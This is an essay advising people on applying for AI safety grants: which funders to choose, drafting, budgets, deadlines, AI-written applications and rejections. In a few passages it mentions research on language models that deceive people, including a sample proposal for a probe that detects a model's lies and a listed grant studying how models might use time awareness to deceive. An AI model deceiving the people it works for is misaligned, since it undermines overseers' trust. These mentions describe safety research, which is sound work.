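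A funder could describe sample projects and where they would rank among those it funds, as Van Nostrand suggested, since it can't post a test score for research proposals. EA Funds promises regular write-ups of representative TAIF grants, which could help if they include some that were only narrowly approved. Even the number of other applicants may be useful. Tufts University's *Telling job seekers how many other people have applied increases applications* (2018) describes a study of 2.3 million LinkedIn users by the economist Laura Gee, in which showing that number led more people to apply, especially women, whether it was high or low. Showing it to potential grant applicants would help to reach hesitant people, but it would not reduce the reviewers' workload.

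Applicants also know things about themselves that reviewers can't learn from a form. The reader who argued with Aird thought people should not apply if, for example, they would almost certainly have to refuse the job. Aird answered a similar worry by saying that a 75% chance of declining only divides the value of an application by four, which still leaves plenty of value if the person might be excellent. That argument holds for someone who might decline, but not for someone who is nearly sure to, or who knows of a serious problem with their own project that reviewers would be unlikely to find.

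Another reader, who was financially secure and motivated, worried that a successful application would take a job from someone who needed the salary or the company of colleagues to keep doing altruistic work. In AI safety, the displaced person might even go to work on making AI more powerful. Aird replied that the best candidate is often much better than the runner-up, that candidates who narrowly miss out often find something else, and that employers sometimes hire two people or nobody. The reader accepted some of this but doubted that most employers could take on an extra person, and estimated that accepting a job would still displace the equivalent of a fifth or a half of a person.

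How much one grant displaces others depends on how the funder divides its money. The LTFF had a bar and no fixed number of places, so one person's grant could hurt others only if heavy spending forced the fund to raise the bar later. In a Lightcone Commons round, evaluators rank projects, and each funded project pushes those ranked below it further from the cut-off. Even there, a financially secure reader has only a weak reason to stay away. If evaluators rank a project higher because it is better, withdrawing it means a worse one gets funded. Someone who could do the work without a grant can say so and ask for less.

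### Looking for people who have not applied

Funders can also seek out the people they want, which avoids a flood of weak applications and reaches people who would ignore a general call. Manifund has historically let anyone apply, but in 2026 it planned to add a scouting or referral programme, or to build a database of everyone in AI safety and have language models pick out who should apply. In Lightcone Commons, evaluators can recommend money for people who never applied, and only have to supply basic information and check for fraud (Habryka, 2026). Gleave had been reluctant to do this in 2020.

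A personal invitation probably also encourages a shy person more than a public one, since it shows that someone has looked at their work and thinks it may be good enough to fund. But scouts tend to find people they have already heard of, a habit the former LTFF manager complained about. Manifund's database might find others, although a language model can only assess people from what they have made public, and newcomers have published little. Bergal considered turning the LTFF into a group of regrantors, but guessed that it would then miss a number of good applications that came in through the form.

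Open applications can turn up valuable projects. Neuronpedia, a tool for studying what happens inside AI models, began as a $2,500 proposal on Manifund, where regrantors noticed it. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use it. One success is little evidence of how many similar proposals fail, but scouts are most likely to miss small requests from people without a reputation.

### Applications written with AI

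The advice dates from a time when even a weak application took an hour or two to write, which kept out people who weren't serious. AI has removed much of that time. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level. Increases ranged from 14% for one British fellowship to 142% for a European one. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the work, think AI caused a significant part of the rise, mainly because the increase began soon after ChatGPT appeared, but they accept that other explanations are possible. Wilsdon said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that early figures for 2026 suggest growth is speeding up.

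Evidence of individual abuse comes from the US National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. NIH (2025) found that AI tools had enabled some lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher, and it does not treat proposals substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own ideas. The limit affects few people. Someone following Michael and Akash's advice would send 20 applications a year to many different places, so the limit would hardly affect them.

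These are mostly large academic funders, and their experience may not carry over to small AI safety funds. Mowshowitz did not say what caused the SFF's torrent of applications, and there was more money to apply for. But even if volumes stay the same, AI weakens Aird's defence, which relied on bad applications being obviously bad. Rees and Wilsdon expect AI to make proposals harder to tell apart. A fund that once rejected a careless page in two minutes may now need half an hour to discover that a fluent proposal has no substance. The ideas may also be getting more alike. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes an analysis of 5,700 confidential US proposals and 131,000 funded awards, which linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeat earlier projects. That is a particular problem for funders who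 use open applications to find ideas they would not have thought of.

Reviewers can use AI too. Rees and Wilsdon suggest using it to check whether applicants' records support their claims, but warn that such systems could favour people who have already succeeded. Mowshowitz found that AI tools helped a lot in the SFF's 2026 round, though the process was still strained.

### Would more reviewing time solve the problem?

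The Long-Term Future Fund tried to get better at noticing underrated ideas by relying on people who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research, and only a minority of it on grants. Habryka similarly told Chen that specialising in grantmaking harms people's judgement because they stop experiencing the work themselves. Caleb Parikh didn't think the fund's part-time approach would work, at least for spending the coming billions, which was one of his reasons for closing the fund.

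This seems to conflict with Bergal's account of a fund that fell behind because everyone was part-time. But Parikh also wrote that dedicated staff help a great deal in getting through small grants, which are what most people following "just apply" request. An applicant who wants $40,000 mainly needs someone to read the form within a month. Someone with a strange but excellent idea also needs the reader to recognise that it is excellent, and even a full-time reviewer might not.

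## How should someone who decides to apply go about it?

*Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* (October 2021) collects the advice Michael Aird kept giving applicants. He wrote it quickly and spoke only for himself, but expected other fund managers to agree with most of it. His advice on what to write is still useful, but he was describing the LTFF and its sister fund as they were then, so what he says about where to apply and how soon to expect an answer is out of date.

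### Choosing a funder

Aird thought applicants should spend at most five minutes choosing between the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, because each would forward applications that suited the other. The main funders now have different rules, so applicants should check that they are eligible and that the funder supports their kind of work. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, is a quick way to look up what a funder has paid for.

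The table is current as of December 2026 and is based on information from EA Funds, Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund.

| Funder | Who can apply | Deadline | What may become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIF | Individuals, new organisations, and existing ones with a new project | None | Grants, unless EA Funds and the grantee agree to keep one private |
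| Lightcone Commons | Individuals, charities and companies, but probably not in Russia or India | None, with rounds about every three months | The fact that someone applied, and any grant |
| SFF | Charities, companies, and projects with a fiscal sponsor | All 2026 deadlines have passed; new applications go into the next round | Recommended grants |
| Manifund | Anyone with a proposal | None for ordinary proposals | The whole proposal, with the proposer's name |

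Before applying to the SFF, independent researchers need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives a grant on someone else's behalf, whereas Lightcone Commons provides a sponsor for individuals whose work it considers charitable. The SFF also requires grantees, by default, to release what they produce as open source.

Lightcone Commons has found it almost impossible to send grants to Russia and India. When an applicant in India suggested a contract for research services instead, Oliver Habryka replied that this might be much easier and promised to look into it.

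Anyone who applies to Lightcone Commons in December may get an answer in January but should plan to wait until April. In his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka said that applications arriving after 23 August would get an answer by about 23 January 2027. He also described a deadline two months before each set of recommendations, which would be late November for the January answers, but then told a commenter that only the first round would close to new applications.

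Smaller programmes may suit some projects better. In mid-2026 Manifund listed several, including a new $1 million round for AI safety projects and $10,000 grants from Leo Gao. Gao wanted unusual, ambitious ideas and had already funded ten. Manifund also recommended BlueDot's Rapid Grants and a fund called AISTOF for quick decisions. Some deadlines were only days away, so applicants should check what is still open. For people who mainly want to study, Coefficient Giving's career development and transition funding covers graduate courses, professional training and self-study.

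### Writing a draft

JJ Hepburn, commenting on Aird's post, described people who said they would apply "later" and were still saying so when Hepburn checked on them. Hepburn now tells them to draft the application straight away, even if they plan to submit it later, because drafting shows them what they are hesitating about. On Lightcone Commons, applicants can submit the draft itself and keep editing it afterwards. The form's four required sections cover the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics. There is no separate question about impact on the world, which is the kind of question that put Elizabeth Van Nostrand off.

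Aird told applicants not to worry about polish and to treat the application as the start of a conversation. They could leave some questions open, describe several ways the project might go and say how they would choose between them. If the idea was promising, a manager would ask about the gaps. But in 2022 he added that reviewers might quickly reject an application if the project's scope, steps or intended benefit was unclear. This warning matters more when reviewers have only minutes for each application, as they did in the SFF's 2026 round. Even in an unpolished application, applicants should state their main uncertainty and how they plan to resolve it.

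Submitting early leaves time to fix an unclear draft. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes an application to the SFF that one of the round's evaluators found too abstract. The applicant rewrote the description before the deadline, using the link the SFF sends for editing a submitted form. Most applicants can't expect an evaluator to comment, but a friend who knows the field could spot the same problem.

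In *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, Eevee (2024) asked about funding for an independent AI safety project, and two people with experience of judging such projects gave more specific advice. Caleb Parikh, one of the two, liked to see a concrete plan, even a basic one, and an account of anything the applicant had already tried. He also wanted to know why a grant would be better than a job or training programme, and how the project fitted into a longer plan. He didn't require any of this, but he found that applications often improved once people had thought about it.

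Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked for clear evidence that the applicant was a good choice, such as past projects or references. Nanda also thought that someone without a research record is unlikely to produce important results alone, so most of the value of a first grant comes from building skills and finding out whether the work suits them. Nanda would still have them make a serious attempt at good research, because people learn fastest that way, but the application should also explain how the grant would help them learn. This makes applying easier for people who doubt themselves, since they don't have to promise a breakthrough.

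### Using AI to write it

Lightcone Commons runs every application through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and shows evaluators the resulting score. Lightcone Commons doesn't say that a high score leads to rejection. EA Funds' pages on TAIF and the SFF's guidance for 2026 contain no rule on AI-written text.

Individual grantmakers may be stricter about AI-written text. Max Harms runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that willingly accept correction, and received more than 100 applications in its first round. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms counts obviously AI-written text against an applicant. Such text might come from someone who isn't fluent in English or is busy doing research, but it might also come from someone who didn't make an effort, or who told an AI agent to find money. One common sign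 was many impressive numbers where Harms wanted insight. Harms admits that this policy hurts talented outsiders, and doesn't object to applicants consulting AI if the result reads as though a human expert wrote it.

Aird's advice about polish is even more useful now, because a plain draft with a few mistakes is safer than a fluent one that sounds like a chatbot.

### Deciding how much to ask for

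Aird suggested offering several budgets and saying what each would buy. For example, an applicant might say they need $3,000 for a laptop and explain what else they could do with $10,000. A funder who likes only part of the plan can then pay for that part. Budgets like this suit the S-process, in which evaluators decide how much to give a project before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. The options should all go in one application, because Lightcone Commons asks people not to submit mutually exclusive applications. With separate applications, two funders might each pay for a different version of the same six months of work.

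Aird also encouraged people to consider a bigger version of their project, since EA Funds sometimes gave more than applicants had requested. If a smaller version looked better, managers would usually suggest it instead of rejecting the application. Harms prefers low requests, because they leave more money for other projects and a funder can easily add more later. But Harms planned to give away only $50,000 to $150,000 in the first round, enough for two to six grants at the median request of $25,000. Applicants can follow both pieces of advice by starting with the smallest budget that would produce a useful result and then saying what more money would add.

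That smallest budget might pay for a pilot. EA Funds also used to give planning grants, such as a few weeks' pay to develop a proposal for a larger grant. TAIF has not said whether it will do the same, so a pilot that tests something is probably a safer request there. The LTFF's norm of paying about 70% of an industry salary was that fund's own practice, so applicants elsewhere should base their budget on what they need.

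### A vague request, rewritten

Suppose someone writes: "I would like $26,000 to study interpretability for six months so that I can contribute to AI safety." Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A reviewer can't tell from this what the applicant would do, or whether a smaller grant would be any use. An invented rewrite might read:

> I want to know whether a lie detector for a language model still works after further training of the model. The detector is a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity. Over five weekends, I reproduced a published probe on one small model. By week six, I aim to have tested it on three retrained versions. I have no publications, so the grant would also help me find out whether I should apply for research jobs. Six weeks would cost $6,000. Six months would cost $26,000 and add larger models and a public write-up.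 If the results are too noisy to answer the question, I will stop at week six and return the remaining money. My main doubt is whether three versions are enough.

A reviewer who doubts the applicant can now offer $6,000, and one who thinks the question is unimportant can say so. The stopping point follows another of Aird's suggestions, that applicants work out what evidence would show whether to renew, change or end a project. The full application should link to the weekend work and explain why the applicant wants a grant instead of a place on a training programme.

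### Comparing a project with the bar

To show donors what extra money would pay for, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of nine grant applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. The amounts ranged from $6,000 to $175,000. The fund didn't say which applications it had accepted, so the list can't show what separated grants from rejections. It does show that different kinds of projects can fall close to the funding bar.

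The cheapest was $6,000 for a researcher with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of an interpretability tool with readable Python programs. The researcher had published on neural networks and planned to measure success by how well the programs predicted the original parts' behaviour and how much the swap hurt the language model's performance.

Another applicant asked for $60,000 for six months of independent research into whether language models can tell past from future, and how that might help them deceive people. This person had also published in major machine-learning venues, but mostly on other subjects, and the plan had several parts. If the two projects were about equally cost-effective, as the fund's description of the list implies, the second must have had roughly ten times the expected benefit.

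A third request was for $25,000 so an expert in international law could finish a book on governing catastrophic risks from AI. Other funders had paid for the earlier parts, so this grant would only need to cover the last few months of work.

Applicants can use these examples to ask how much their own project would achieve for its cost, and how much evidence they have that they can do it. But a thinner CV shouldn't put them off. All nine projects involved people with relevant experience, and none was a newcomer's first test of whether research suited them. Asya Bergal set a lower bar for such tests at the LTFF. The list is also only a rough guide to TAIF's bar, because different people set that bar.

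### Flagging deadlines and applying to several funders

Applicants should give the date by which they need an answer and say what happens if it comes later. In 2021 Aird told applicants that EA Funds typically decided within three weeks, and sooner if they explained why the matter was urgent, but those times no longer apply. On Lightcone Commons, a direct grantor may be able to meet an applicant's deadline, because direct grantors have budgets they can spend without waiting for the round. Habryka expected few such grants in the first round, but hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money within two weeks of applying. The SFF's speculation grants are also available between rounds, and usually reach organisations within a month of approval.

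Aird and Parikh both recommended applying to several funders. Aird added that applicants should tell each one about the others so that the funders can coordinate. He knew of a project that the EA Infrastructure Fund and Open Philanthropy had both approved, and the two then agreed on who would pay for what.

Applicants can reuse most of their text, and some platforms already share applications. Lightcone Commons has imported proposals from Manifund and a newer site, grantmaking.ai, so applicants should check whether theirs is already there before writing another. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains that applications to that specialist fund also enter the standard round. Harms now finds applications on the platform too, and asks applicants to mention corrigibility.

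This sharing is a problem for anyone who needs privacy. Harms treats applications as public and regards a request for secrecy as a small warning sign. Lightcone Commons suggests leaving out highly sensitive details and asking evaluators to get in touch for them. Someone who doesn't want their employer to know they are seeking funding would be better off applying to TAIF than posting a public proposal on Manifund.

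### After a rejection

Aird advised applicants rejected without feedback to rethink the project, get comments from people who know the field, and apply again with a new version. It helps to ask those people to explain the project back before giving an opinion. If they can't, the application needs rewriting. If they understand the project but don't see why the answer matters, the applicant needs a better question. If they doubt that the applicant can do it, a small pilot will help more than new wording.

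Reapplying can work when the project improves. Harms more or less turned down early proposals from several people, then funded them in the first round after they came back with much better ideas.

Some rejections are more informative than others. On Lightcone Commons, a rejection could mean that several evaluators read the proposal and ranked it low, or only that it fell outside all their areas and nobody looked at it closely. A reasonable rule is to change plans after about three rejections from funders who probably read a clear version of the proposal, if well-informed friends also have doubts. If those friends are enthusiastic, it makes more sense to continue the project in spare time and reapply when there is more money or the SFF has a new panel.

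An applicant who changes plans can still work on AI safety. If the grant was mainly a way to learn, as Nanda thinks most first research grants are, a job or a mentored programme may teach them as much.
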